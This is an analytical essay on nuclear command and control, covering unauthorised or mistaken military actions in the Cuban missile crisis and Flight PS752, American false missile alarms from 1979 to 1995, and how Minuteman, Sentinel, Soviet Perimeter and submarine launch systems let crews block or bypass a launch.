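In Washington, Kennedy and his advisers assumed the Soviet government had ordered the shot. Kennedy could not reconcile this with the message Khrushchev had sent the night before, and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, admitted that he did not know how to interpret the shot. According to *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador that evening that the president was under strong pressure to order return fire, and that this could start a chain reaction that would be very hard to stop.

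Plokhy argues that Khrushchev's fear of losing control over his troops became a key factor in his decision to accept Kennedy's offer and remove the missiles. But Malinovsky wrote in his telegram that an agreement was already emerging when the plane was shot down, so the shootdown may not have been necessary for a settlement. Even if it did help, that would be a weak defence of the two generals. At the meeting that approved the withdrawal, Khrushchev also said he had issued an order for a retaliatory strike if the Americans attacked.

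The chain did contain checkpoints. Serovoi referred the demand upwards, as he should have, and Garbuz was there to give a second opinion. But Garbuz had the same information as Grechko and the same fear of an invasion, so his consent added very little as a check. To the battalion that fired, the order looked like any other order from headquarters.

### General Power's uncoded message

General Thomas Power ran Strategic Air Command (SAC). On 24 October, shortly after its bombers and missiles went to DEFCON 2, he addressed all his units over unencrypted radio so that Soviet listeners could hear him.

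Raymond Garthoff, an American official who took part in the crisis, wrote that Power had been ordered to go on full alert but not told how, and decided to "rub it in". By his account, none of the president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs knew about the broadcast. Garthoff's source was SAC's intelligence chief, who said he was present when Power gave the order.

Scott Sagan later found the text of a message Power sent uncoded, and it is less swaggering than Garthoff's account suggests. Power asked for calm judgement and told his men to telephone if instructions were unclear, or to get in touch if they were unsure what to do and had time. This comes close to telling them to use the checkpoints. The text doesn't explain why he sent it uncoded, and he could have meant both to steady his crews and to impress the Soviets.

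Sources also disagree about the alert itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes in *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that commanders moved to DEFCON 2 on their own initiative, upsetting Kennedy's careful signalling, whereas Garthoff writes that Power was obeying an order. Burr, in *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis*, places the move within hours of Kennedy's speech on 22 October, two days earlier than most accounts do. He reports that by the 24th SAC had 1,436 bombers, 145 missiles and about 2,900 nuclear weapons ready.

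Plokhy says the alert made Khrushchev believe that an attack on the Soviet Union was coming. It is unclear how much the broadcast contributed, because Soviet monitors would have noticed the forces moving anyway. This case is weaker evidence of a commander escalating on his own than the U-2 case is.

### Tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba

The Soviet force in Cuba had two kinds of nuclear weapon under different controls. The strategic missiles could reach American cities, and as far as the National Security Archive (2013) can establish, commanders could not physically use them without codes from Moscow. The tactical weapons, meant for use against an invasion, had no such barrier. There were 98 warheads for them: 80 for cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles, 12 for short-range rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft.

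Sources disagree on whether anyone in Cuba had permission to use the tactical missiles. A draft order of 8 September 1962 would have let local commanders decide whether to use them if the Americans attacked and the commanders could not contact Moscow, but Malinovsky never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, revealed the draft at a conference in Havana in 1992 and said that Malinovsky had given the same permission orally before the commanders left. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported from the conference that Pliyev had sole discretion to use the missiles. *Warsaw Pact*, an article on the alliance's nuclear arrangements, says that he had no authority to use them at any time in the crisis.

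In a telegram on 22 October, Malinovsky ordered Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion but excluded all nuclear warheads from the order. On the 27th, Moscow sent another telegram categorically forbidding the use of tactical nuclear weapons without its permission. The Archive sees the ban as indirect evidence that commanders had expected to use them. It could equally be a precaution by leaders who had never given permission and wanted to make sure everyone knew that. Given the telegrams, an oral permission is plausible up to 22 October but hard to believe after that.

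The Archive nevertheless concludes that the tactical weapons would "most definitely be used in a first salvo" if American forces had landed. That is too strong, because after the 27th using them would have required disobedience or a new order from Moscow, and possibly help from a second organisation. The memoir of Nikolai Beloborodov, who was in charge of the warheads, describes a separate and highly centralised system for handling them. But the ban was only a written order, and Grechko and Garbuz had ignored a prohibition the same day because they thought an attack was imminent. American planners discounted the possibility that tactical warheads were on the island, so they would have ordered a landing without knowing that it might provoke a nuclear attack.

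### What Ellsberg heard in the Pacific

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked on nuclear command and control at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded mainly by the US Air Force. His *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* recounts that in the autumn of 1959 he was on Okinawa with a team studying the subject for Admiral Harry Felt, the American commander in the Pacific. He found that Eisenhower had secretly authorized commanders like Felt to use nuclear weapons if, among other circumstances, they lost contact with Washington. Ellsberg is quoted in the Green Party's *The Doomsday Machine Summary* as saying that such outages were "a daily occurrence" in the Pacific. By his account, Felt had in turn delegated authority to commanders below him, who regularly lost contact with Hawaii.

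The most worrying officer Ellsberg met was a major at Kunsan in South Korea, whose 12 planes each carried a 1.1-megaton bomb for targets in Russia and China. The major "felt he could order these planes into action", Ellsberg told a news conference in 1977 (*Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, Papers Past). In his 2017 book, *The Doomsday Machine*, Ellsberg says the major knew he was not supposed to launch without orders, but claimed a commander's right to protect his force if he lost contact and believed it was in danger. The pilots were then supposed to circle and return unless they received an order to proceed. The major thought most of them would return if no order came.

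Declassified papers support what Ellsberg said about the senior commanders. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) dates Eisenhower's approval of the instructions to late 1959. Ellsberg had publicly described such an authorisation 21 years before the papers came out. The commanders of SAC, the European Command and the Atlantic Command were among those who held the authority. The conditions were narrow on paper. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* refers to an authenticated nuclear attack on the United States when communication with the Joint Chiefs was impossible. Censors have removed the text on what the commander could then do, along with the entire section on limitations.

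No document confirms the conversation at Kunsan. Ellsberg's brother hid Ellsberg's nuclear papers in a rubbish dump, where a storm destroyed them, and Ellsberg's book relies on memory, notes and files declassified since, according to Undark. The major's reported reasoning is still believable because it didn't depend on any secret authority. He took a general principle about protecting one's forces and applied it to hydrogen bombs.

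The presidents predelegated so that retaliation would remain possible if Washington was destroyed. According to the National Security Archive, they also hoped that written instructions would keep a clash involving American forces overseas from automatically becoming a general nuclear war. The Archive leaves open whether the instructions gave commanders more leeway than Eisenhower intended. Knight-Boyle says the last formal predelegation ended in 1992, but the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cites unnamed sources who said in 1998 that some elements still existed.

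The number of officers who believe they are allowed to launch matters as much as how careful each one is. If 20 such officers lose contact in a crisis, and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly launching, the chance that at least one does so is about 18%.

### Flight PS752

In a more recent case, which did not involve nuclear weapons, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 on 8 January 2020, minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. An official inquiry set out the steps that led to the shootdown.

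Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board found in its final report, published in March 2021, that the crew of a mobile missile launcher had failed to realign it properly after moving it, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator tried to report the target to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through. Procedures barred him from firing if he could not reach the centre and had no order to fire, but he launched one missile and then a second.

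The board belonged to the state whose forces had fired, and it relied on the military for this account. A Canadian forensic team, which had good reason to be suspicious, also concluded in June 2021 that the operator had probably acted on his own after misidentifying the plane. It found no evidence that senior officials had ordered the attack, but blamed them for leaving the airspace open and organising the air defences poorly.

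The rule for what the operator should do if he lost contact was right, but nothing in the launcher enforced it. Losing contact cut him off from the people who might have told him that the target was an airliner, though it did not make him fire. He had to decide alone, in a few seconds and with a faulty bearing.

The causes in the five cases divide roughly as follows.

| Case | Permission in advance | Lost contact | Misread orders | Personal choice |
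|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 over Cuba | Only if attacked | Pliyev was resting | No, both generals knew the ban | Decisive |
| Power's broadcast | Probably for the alert, not for the plain language | No | No sign of it | Probable |
| Tactical weapons in Cuba | Oral at most, ended by 27 October | A condition in the unsigned draft | Possible with oral orders | Never tested |
| The major at Kunsan | None known | Frequent in the region | He stretched a general principle | Stated, never tested |
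| Flight PS752 | No | Yes | No, he misread the target | Yes, he fired without approval |

### The power to stop and the power to start

Personal choice appears in every row, and it also made Petrov useful. A military that trains its officers to follow their own judgement when the rules seem wrong will get some Petrovs and some Grechkos. Rules and training cannot easily produce one without the other. Equipment can let an officer stop a launch without letting him start one, if the weapon requires both his consent and something only the leader can supply.

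The strategic missiles in Cuba came close to this arrangement, since launching them required both the crews and codes from Moscow. Permissive action links apply the same requirement to individual warheads. With such a lock on B-59's torpedo, the crew could not have detonated the warhead without a code, even if they had obeyed Savitsky's reported order. A lock would also have stopped the major at Kunsan, whatever he believed about a commander's rights.

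The lock works only while the code stays with the leader. If a president wants retaliation to be possible after his own death, somebody else must have the codes or a way to obtain them, and such predelegation again gives a subordinate the power to start a nuclear war. A leader who fears losing contact later could also release the codes early in a crisis. The weapons would then remain unlocked when local commanders are most likely to expect an attack. But if the codes stay at the top, an enemy who destroys the capital might disable the whole arsenal.

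A lock also opens, as designed, for a mistaken order that comes with the code. If the leader has believed a false alarm, the only remaining protection is somebody who can still refuse to carry out the order.

The larger gap is that none of the force used in these cases was nuclear. The missile that hit the U-2 needed no code, Savitsky had 21 conventional torpedoes, and Power's broadcast used only a radio. Each of these means could have changed what the other side's leader believed about an attack, and so led to a nuclear order that was properly authorised at every step.

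Governments could hardly put coded locks on all these weapons, because ships and air-defence units must be able to defend themselves within seconds. Governments can, however, withdraw particular permissions during a crisis, as Malinovsky did with missiles and fighters. His order about fighters came the day after the U-2 was shot down. Like the ban that Grechko and Garbuz broke, it depended on the men who received it to obey.

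## Official records of false alarms and delays

The commanders in the last section acted on what they believed the other side was doing. A belief that a nuclear attack is under way usually starts with the warning system, and the official records of that system's mistakes are better evidence than memory. After a run of false alarms in 1979 and 1980, the American defence secretary sent the president several written explanations, NORAD officers drew up a chronology, and two senators counted how often a warning had led to a conference call.

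### Eighteen months of conferences

An American missile warning can go through three levels of conference call: Missile Display, Threat Assessment, and Missile Attack, which includes the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gives the number of calls at each level from January 1979 through June 1980.

| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 | Total |
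|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile Display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat Assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile Attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

About 96% of the display conferences were routine. Display conferences stopped at least 97% of the 147 possible threats. At most four went further, and threat assessments stopped those. Two of the four came from computer faults, which the senators discuss separately from sensor detections, so the share stopped by display conferences may be closer to 99%.

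Neither percentage is the probability that an officer catches a false alarm. Many of the 147 were probably easy to dismiss. The perfect record at the next level rests on four cases. A conference that wrongly passed half of all false alarms would still stop four in a row about 6% of the time. One of the four wasn't false, because the Soviet missiles were real, though they weren't headed for America.

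The count also leaves out most equipment faults. NORAD spokesmen thought that a computer or communications device sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of this before June 1980.

### Real objects, wrongly read

In October 1960 an early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. Radar measures distance by timing echoes. An echo takes about a thirtieth of a second to return from a missile 5,000 km away and more than two and a half seconds from the moon, so the equipment presumably matched the moon's echoes to pulses it had sent later. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), citing a declassified history of American warning systems, reports that people quickly understood the alarm was false, but it gives no times and does not explain how they knew.

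The events of 3 October 1979 are much better documented. At 4 a.m. the Pentagon war room telephoned William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom told Brzezinski later that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), that one of three radars on the West Coast had reported, with "high confidence", a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon.

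Technically the duty officer should then have moved to a "NUCFLASH" call, which would have brought in Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. (The senators do not mention this kind of call among their three levels.) The duty officer and his colleagues considered it, but no second radar confirmed the track, the predicted time of impact was passing, and he decided against it. Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat its confidence in the system while he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

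The official explanation became more definite over the next year. Two days after the alarm, Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, wrote that the cause was still undetermined. A falling Soviet space object now seemed less likely, and the software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles. A year later, Hart and Goldwater listed the cause as a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. They may have seen a later analysis, but they do not describe one.

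In March 1980 Soviet submarines fired training missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. The first calculation of where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, recorded that the threat assessment conference began at 9:32 p.m. and ended five minutes later, after trackers had placed the impacts in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Strategic Air Command had already changed its readiness at 9:30. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted airliner from which the president could run a nuclear war, began to roll at 9:32. Odom thought the officers might have been able to avoid the conference, but that calling it was prudent.

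The false alarm of 25 January 1995 also came from a real object, a rocket that scientists launched from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice did not reach the crews who ran the early-warning radars. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

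This is the only alarm in this group known to have reached a head of state while it was going on, and it is the most poorly documented. Russia has published no inquiry. No official chronology supports the various numbers of minutes given in retellings, and no public document establishes what Russian forces did during the alarm. Yeltsin's statement is weak evidence of danger, since he was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reason to want to look in command.

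### False data from a working warning system

On 9 November 1979, data simulating a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning display. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed on a memo for President Carter in which Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the alarm. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, and the system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false, and the war room called a Threat Assessment Conference.

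Within a minute, officers at SAC and in the war room noticed that data from some satellites and radars contradicted the alarm. These sensors reported to them directly as well as through NORAD, and they were working normally and showed no attack. By Brown's account, the conference dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes. Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated.

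Other evidence suggests that the six-minute figure is optimistic. According to the headline of a later National Security Archive posting, eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. But NORAD officers told Senator Hart that they had seen a very high probability of error almost from the outset, according to the Archive's 2012 account. NORAD may have lagged behind the other centres, or the two claims may use different starting points. Brown had an interest in reassuring Carter, as the NORAD officers did in reassuring Hart.

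Nobody established exactly how the test data had got through. General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, reported in March 1980 that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the failure, and that it could have been human error, computer error or both. He also wrote that stringent safeguards now ruled out a repetition. Brown had given Carter a similar assurance in November. Yet test data had entered the system as real data twice more that March, on the 5th and 6th, according to the Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980). A general was overseeing the test each time, and NORAD recognised the first error immediately.

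A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When the chip failed, it changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they showed nothing wrong, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts.

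At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and seconds later it showed 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Even so, in less than two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, adds that the war room's display stayed clear for the first 12 minutes, then showed 200 missiles, and later showed 220 that had supposedly all landed already.

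The officers at the command posts concluded within two or three minutes that the data were wrong, as Brown (1980) told Carter the following week in *False Missile Alerts*. According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers reached this conclusion because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of any plausible attack, and the indicated attack differed from one command post to another.

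The last two clues were luck, because the equipment happened to produce a different error for each post, which revealed the fault. If it had sent the same believable attack to every post, only the sensors would have contradicted it, which is roughly what happened in November.

The incident formally lasted 32 minutes. The chronology by Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications*, puts 12 minutes between the display conference and the threat assessment. The duty officer in the war room called the threat assessment partly to end the confusion and let everybody know there was no attack. But this also started a standard procedure in the Pacific, where a command aircraft prepared to leave. According to Hart and Goldwater, it took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. In Washington, the president's airborne command post taxied into position and the senior watch officer held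 it there, according to the fact sheet that Carter read on 5 June.

NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. A software trap installed after the first alarm did not stop it. SAC's crews started their engines again, but NORAD reported almost immediately that it had no confidence in the displays. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that this time there was no threat assessment and the president's aircraft did not move. SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

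The officers were quicker on 6 June partly because they had seen the same thing three days before. Brown, however, worried that repeated false alarms would cause people to ignore a real one, and he told Carter that he was determined to prevent this.

### Whether slowness helped

Slow communication may have protected everyone in these cases. When a duty officer has to telephone a warning to a general, each person asks questions, and while they talk the sensors gather more data or the predicted explosions fail to occur. No designer planned this extra time, and a faster link would deliver the same error to the president sooner, with less evidence to contradict it.

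The alarm of October 1979 fits the argument best. The duty officer was persuaded because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing, and he needed time to be sure of both. He also departed from the procedure, so the delay was his own decision and not part of the design. Time also mattered in March 1980, because the trackers needed it to work out where the missiles were going, and probably in 1995 for the same reason. But in March 1980 the officers spent those minutes in a conference that existed for that purpose, so the margin was not accidental.

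The argument does not fit the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 well. Evidence against the alarms was available within about a minute, because some sensors reported to the command posts by a path that bypassed NORAD's computers. More time helped people agree but gave them little new information.

Of the six alarms whose resolution is reasonably clear, the evidence took time to emerge in three, and an independent sensor check was decisive in the other three. The difference follows from the cause of the alarm. Officers must wait for a longer track or another sensor when a real object has been detected and misidentified, whereas the raw sensor data already show no attack when a computer error produced the alarm, provided that somebody can see them.

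Only some sensors offered that protection. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites and the main radars watching for submarine-launched missiles reported directly to all four command posts. Data from all the other sensors went only to NORAD, which analysed them and passed on the results. Officers elsewhere could check whether the satellites had detected a launch, but they could not check NORAD's reading of the northern radars against the original data.

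Telephone queries helped in a narrower way. On 3 June NORAD did not know what it was transmitting, and it learned from SAC's call that something was wrong. The Pentagon then made such queries part of the system by keeping a voice line open between the command centres. SAC also changed its instructions to its duty officer, who had been required to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Under most conditions, he now had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors first.

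### Whose minutes they are

Every minute spent checking a warning reduces the time the president has to decide. Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff, later wrote that Brzezinski knew the president would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation. In Gates's account, which the Archive quotes and dates to 9 November 1979, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report roughly 250 missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski waited for confirmation. He was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

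Gates heard this account from Brzezinski and published it in 1996, but the events may have happened on a different night. If the account is accurate, waiting kept a false alarm from reaching President Carter. In a real attack, the same delay would have used up several of the few minutes he had to respond.

Odom had considered this exchange a month earlier. He wrote that the White House switchboard could have put Brzezinski and Carter on the line instantly in October 1979, but they would have had only uncertain data, "on which no confident decision could have been made". He was surely right about a single missile that one radar showed heading for the sea. His answer is less reassuring for a mass attack, where the six minutes that Brown reported for November would be 40% of a submarine-launched missile's 15-minute flight. The whole incident of 3 June, from SAC's first false display to the end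 of the threat assessment, lasted slightly longer than the flight of a Soviet land-based missile. The officers were not hurrying, since they already knew the alarm was false, but Hart and Goldwater still asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data.

Because the time is so short, forces move before anyone has finished assessing the warning. Brown called this a necessary consequence of keeping the bombers on the ground, where they had to be ready to escape. He stressed that starting engines was not even the beginning of a retaliatory attack. He was correct about American procedure, but a Soviet officer watching SAC could not be sure of that. Reporters asked whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, and so on in a chain reaction. A Pentagon official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American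 ones.

### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

A person, not a sensor, caused the best-known recent false alarm. According to the timeline from the Federal Communications Commission's investigation, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency began an unannounced drill at 8:05 a.m., during a change of shift, by playing a recording that imitated a call from the military. The recording included the word "exercise" but also, by mistake, the sentence "This is not a drill." The other officers on duty understood that it was a drill, but the officer at the alert terminal later wrote that he had believed the attack was real. At 8:07 he sent a warning of an incoming missile to mobile phones and broadcasters across the state, which he could do without anyone else's approval.

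The agency knew about the mistake within minutes, and the military confirmed that there had been no launch. But the agency had no procedure or message ready for withdrawing a false alert. Officials discussed which kind of message the rules allowed and consulted the federal emergency agency. The correction reached people's phones 38 minutes after the warning, at 8:45.

The Hawaii alert went to the public and had no role in launching weapons, so it doesn't show how a nuclear command would have behaved. But it exposes a weakness in the argument for delay, which protects people only if it slows the error itself. The false alert needed only one officer and took two minutes, while the slow consultations delayed only the correction. The Pacific Command's aircraft on 3 June 1980 is a smaller example, since it took off on an order that was already out of date. Hawaii later required a second person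 to approve an alert and prepared a way to cancel one.

### What the files leave out

The people who ran the warning system wrote most of these records, and their accounts varied by audience. In early June 1980 Brown told Carter privately that the latest alarms "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and that the fixes should go ahead with a minimum of publicity. A week later he advised Carter to tell the public there was "no chance" of any irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, had written after the November alarm that such alerts were not rare and that complacency about them disturbed him.

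The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a memo by the assistant secretary responsible for command systems, describes a call on 13 June in which the Pentagon told the major commands how to respond to future warnings. The government released the memo in January 2025 but withheld the instructions.

The Senate count covers 18 months, and the United States has released no comparable figures for the decades since the 1980s. GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in its 1981 report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* that a separate test facility and new checks on outgoing messages should prevent both kinds of error. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether they did. According to the Archive, Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, wrote in the early 1990s that failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures.

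The other nuclear powers have published almost no such records. Moscow has not released conference counts or inquiry reports, so the history of its false alarms, including Petrov's, depends on memoirs and interviews. China has published no record of false alarms. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether American officers were better at catching errors than their Soviet, Russian or Chinese counterparts, or whether more of the errors they caught were simply written down.

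Even the American files contain little evidence of how the same officers would behave in a serious crisis. Scott Sagan argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or if relations had been more tense. False warnings also occurred during the Cuban missile crisis, some involving NORAD, and for many years hardly anyone outside the military knew about them.

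## Launch systems that can bypass the crew

None of the false alarms in those records led to a launch order. If one had, the order would have gone to launch crews, whose ability to stop it depended partly on their equipment. Both the United States and the Soviet Union built ways to fire land-based missiles without any action by the officers responsible for them.

### Votes in a Minuteman squadron

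American officers control the Minuteman III missiles from underground launch control centres, 15 at each of three bases. Each base has three isolated networks, according to The Electric's *Sentinel work continuing; officials considering local impact* (2026), which makes five centres per network, or squadron.

Two officers staff each centre, and they must act together to send what the Air Force calls a launch vote. A missile needs votes from two separate crews, according to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article based on interviews with missile officers. A crew can also send a command to inhibit a launch, which would stop colleagues acting without authority. But if the launch is authorised, several other crews together can override the crew inhibiting it.

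Voting protects well against a rogue crew but hardly at all against a mistaken order from the president, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose any two of the five crews can launch, and leave inhibiting aside. Stopping an order would take refusals from four crews. If each had a 20% chance of refusing, independently of the others (an invented figure), the squadron would fail to launch only about 0.7% of the time. An unauthorised launch would take two willing crews. If each had a 1% chance of being willing, the chance of finding two such crews on duty would be about 0.1%, and they would also need the right codes.

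Even four refusals might not stop a launch. The National Park Service, which preserves a Minuteman launch centre in South Dakota as a museum, says the second vote could come from an airborne command post instead of another centre.

The Airborne Launch Control System can also replace the underground crews altogether. Air Force missile officers operate it from the E-6B Mercury, a Navy aircraft. On 5 November 2025 they used it to launch an unarmed Minuteman III from California to a Pacific test range about 4,200 miles away, according to *GT 254*, a report from DVIDS, the US military's media service. They do this once a year and also take part in simulated launches, the latest in Montana in September 2026.

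Official accounts of the aircraft's purpose differ slightly. It is there in case the launch centres are damaged or unable to respond, according to Eurasia Review's *Simulated Launch Tests Validate Land-Based U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (2026). An officer told Wiese that it could launch the missiles even if all the crews "were compromised in some way", which could mean dead, captured or disobedient.

The ground equipment has a related backup mode that cuts the crew out of the launch sequence if the crew seems unable to do its job, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*. A valid code must still come from outside before any missile can fire. The equipment might not distinguish a crew that has decided to do nothing from a dead one. The Air Force does not seem to have said publicly whether a healthy crew could keep the aircraft from taking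 over.

The officers on the aircraft are still a checkpoint, since they have to turn keys too. But there are only a few of them, and they would know little more about the reasons for an order than the crews they were replacing.

### What is public about Sentinel

Sentinel, the missile that will replace Minuteman III, comes with new silos, launch centres and communications. The Air Force aims for initial capability in the early 2030s, according to DVIDS's *Delivering deterrence* (2026). It plans a command centre at each of the three bases and 24 launch centres, down from 45, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM Restructure to Bring ‘More Capability Faster,’ Top Commanders Say*. Each base would have eight launch centres, possibly with more staff in each. The plan could still change. The Air Force has reopened its environmental review and expects to finish it in spring 2028,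 according to KRTV's *Air Force seeks public input on revised Sentinel plans for Montana*.

Crews of two officers will stay on alert around the clock, according to a fact sheet from the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center, and any launch will still have a "human in the loop", according to an Associated Press caption in Newsday. A single officer anywhere in the chain would meet that description. The checkpoints depend more on how many centres must agree, and on whether the new command centres on the bases can launch missiles or override a crew. Neither appears to be public. If all eight centres at a base shared one network and the two-vote rule stayed, stopping an order would require seven crews to refuse it, instead of four.

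The Air Force also plans to keep the airborne route. The War Zone reports that the Navy's replacement for the E-6B will support only submarines, so the Air Force is planning its own aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Starting to Ramp Up Development of New NC3 Aircraft*.

### Direct launch in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union set up its Strategic Rocket Forces in December 1959, and its first missile units had fairly simple means of command, according to the Nautilus Institute's *RUSSIA’S NC3 AND EARLY WARNING SYSTEMS*. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on the later systems, described how the means of command developed. At first, officers at army, division and regiment headquarters each had to receive an order and act on it as it passed down the chain. In the late 1960s this could still involve opening a sealed packet by hand. Automated links then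 took over more of the relaying, until a command from the top could reach the launchers themselves.

Bruce Blair reported in the 1990s that the General Staff could launch missiles by remote control from its own command posts, bypassing the commanders and crews in between. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book edited by Pavel Podvig, gives a compatible description. The General Staff's central command post sends the order with a code that proves it is genuine and the codes that release the weapons, using the normal chain and many backup channels at once.

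Soviet designers put a different check on the leader. According to the chapter, the leader could not issue a launch order until the early-warning system had sent a "missile attack" signal, which normally required satellites to detect missiles and radars to confirm them. To strike first, the leader would need officers at the General Staff to generate the signal by hand. Both the leader and the defence minister would have to order this, so the leader could not start a war alone.

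The American president faces no comparable obstacle. But the Soviet check protected against a reckless leader much better than against a deceived one, because a convincing false alarm would supply the signal. (Podvig later concluded that Soviet leaders would in practice have waited for nuclear explosions before launching.)

All of this depends on very little evidence. According to a note to the chapter, there is "almost no information" about the Russian system. The chapter's main source is a 1995 book by Blair, supplemented by two 1994 works by Yarynich and a magazine article. Because Blair and Yarynich worked together, agreement among the three writers is weaker confirmation than it looks.

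### Perimeter

Centralised launch created a problem, since an attack that killed the leaders in Moscow might also prevent any retaliation. Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, was part of the Soviet solution. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, retaliation without the leader would go roughly like this:

1. During a crisis or after a warning, the leader gives a command centre permission in advance to retaliate, probably along with the preliminary command that connects the launch system.
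2. Equipment checks whether the centre still has contact with the leader.
3. Sensors look for seismic shocks and other effects of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
4. If contact has gone and the sensors have detected explosions, the officers in the centre can order a launch with codes of their own.
5. Perimeter's command rockets take off and broadcast the order and the codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the missile fields. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their regimental crews.

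An earlier plan would have left out the officers, who matter in the fourth step. Once somebody activated Perimeter, it would have launched the command rockets automatically unless it received an order to stop within a certain time. The Soviet Union rejected this plan because the countdown might be impossible to stop, and according to the chapter, "by all indications" it never deployed Perimeter in that form.

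The resulting system predelegated launch authority under set conditions. Automation gathered the evidence and transmitted the order, but a few officers in a bunker had to decide whether to launch. They took over the roles of both the dead leader and the launch crews.

Yarynich defended Perimeter as a protection against hasty decisions. A leader who received a doubtful warning could activate it and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real and killed him. A leader without such a system has to worry that if he waits, he will lose the chance to respond. The argument is plausible, and it would have mattered most in a case like the Petrov alarm, if that alarm had reached the Soviet leadership.

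However, the officers in the bunker would have been in a bad position to judge whether an attack was real, because by the time their decision mattered they would have lost contact with the people who could tell them. A single nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, perhaps an accident, together with a breakdown in communications might have met both technical conditions. Any officers in the room would also have relied on the same equipment. But one missing condition would have been enough to hold them back, and a false alarm from the satellites could not by itself imitate an explosion.

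Even the bunker's location is uncertain. The chapter suggests that a command centre under Yamantau Mountain might have had this role. The War Zone's *Putin Reveals Existence Of New Nuclear Command Bunker* instead connects Perimeter with Kosvinsky Kamen, where parts of the bunker are reportedly under about 1,000 feet of granite. Perimeter may still exist in some form.

### Submarines

Nobody ashore can fire a submarine's missiles by remote control. The crew has to receive the order, bring the boat to the right depth, hold it steady and prepare the missiles. Several officers must each do a separate part. Most of the more than a hundred people aboard would know little about the order, but any one of several could delay the launch, and the captain could probably stop it.

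American submarines now also need a code from outside, so a launch depends on both the crew's cooperation and higher command.

British submarines depend more on the crew. The BBC reported in 2007 that British nuclear weapons had never had permissive action links, partly because the Royal Navy had objected to the suggestion that its officers might disobey. Only the prime minister can authorise a launch, but the crew does not need a code from London to carry one out. The safeguards against an unauthorised launch are discipline and the captain's inability to launch alone.

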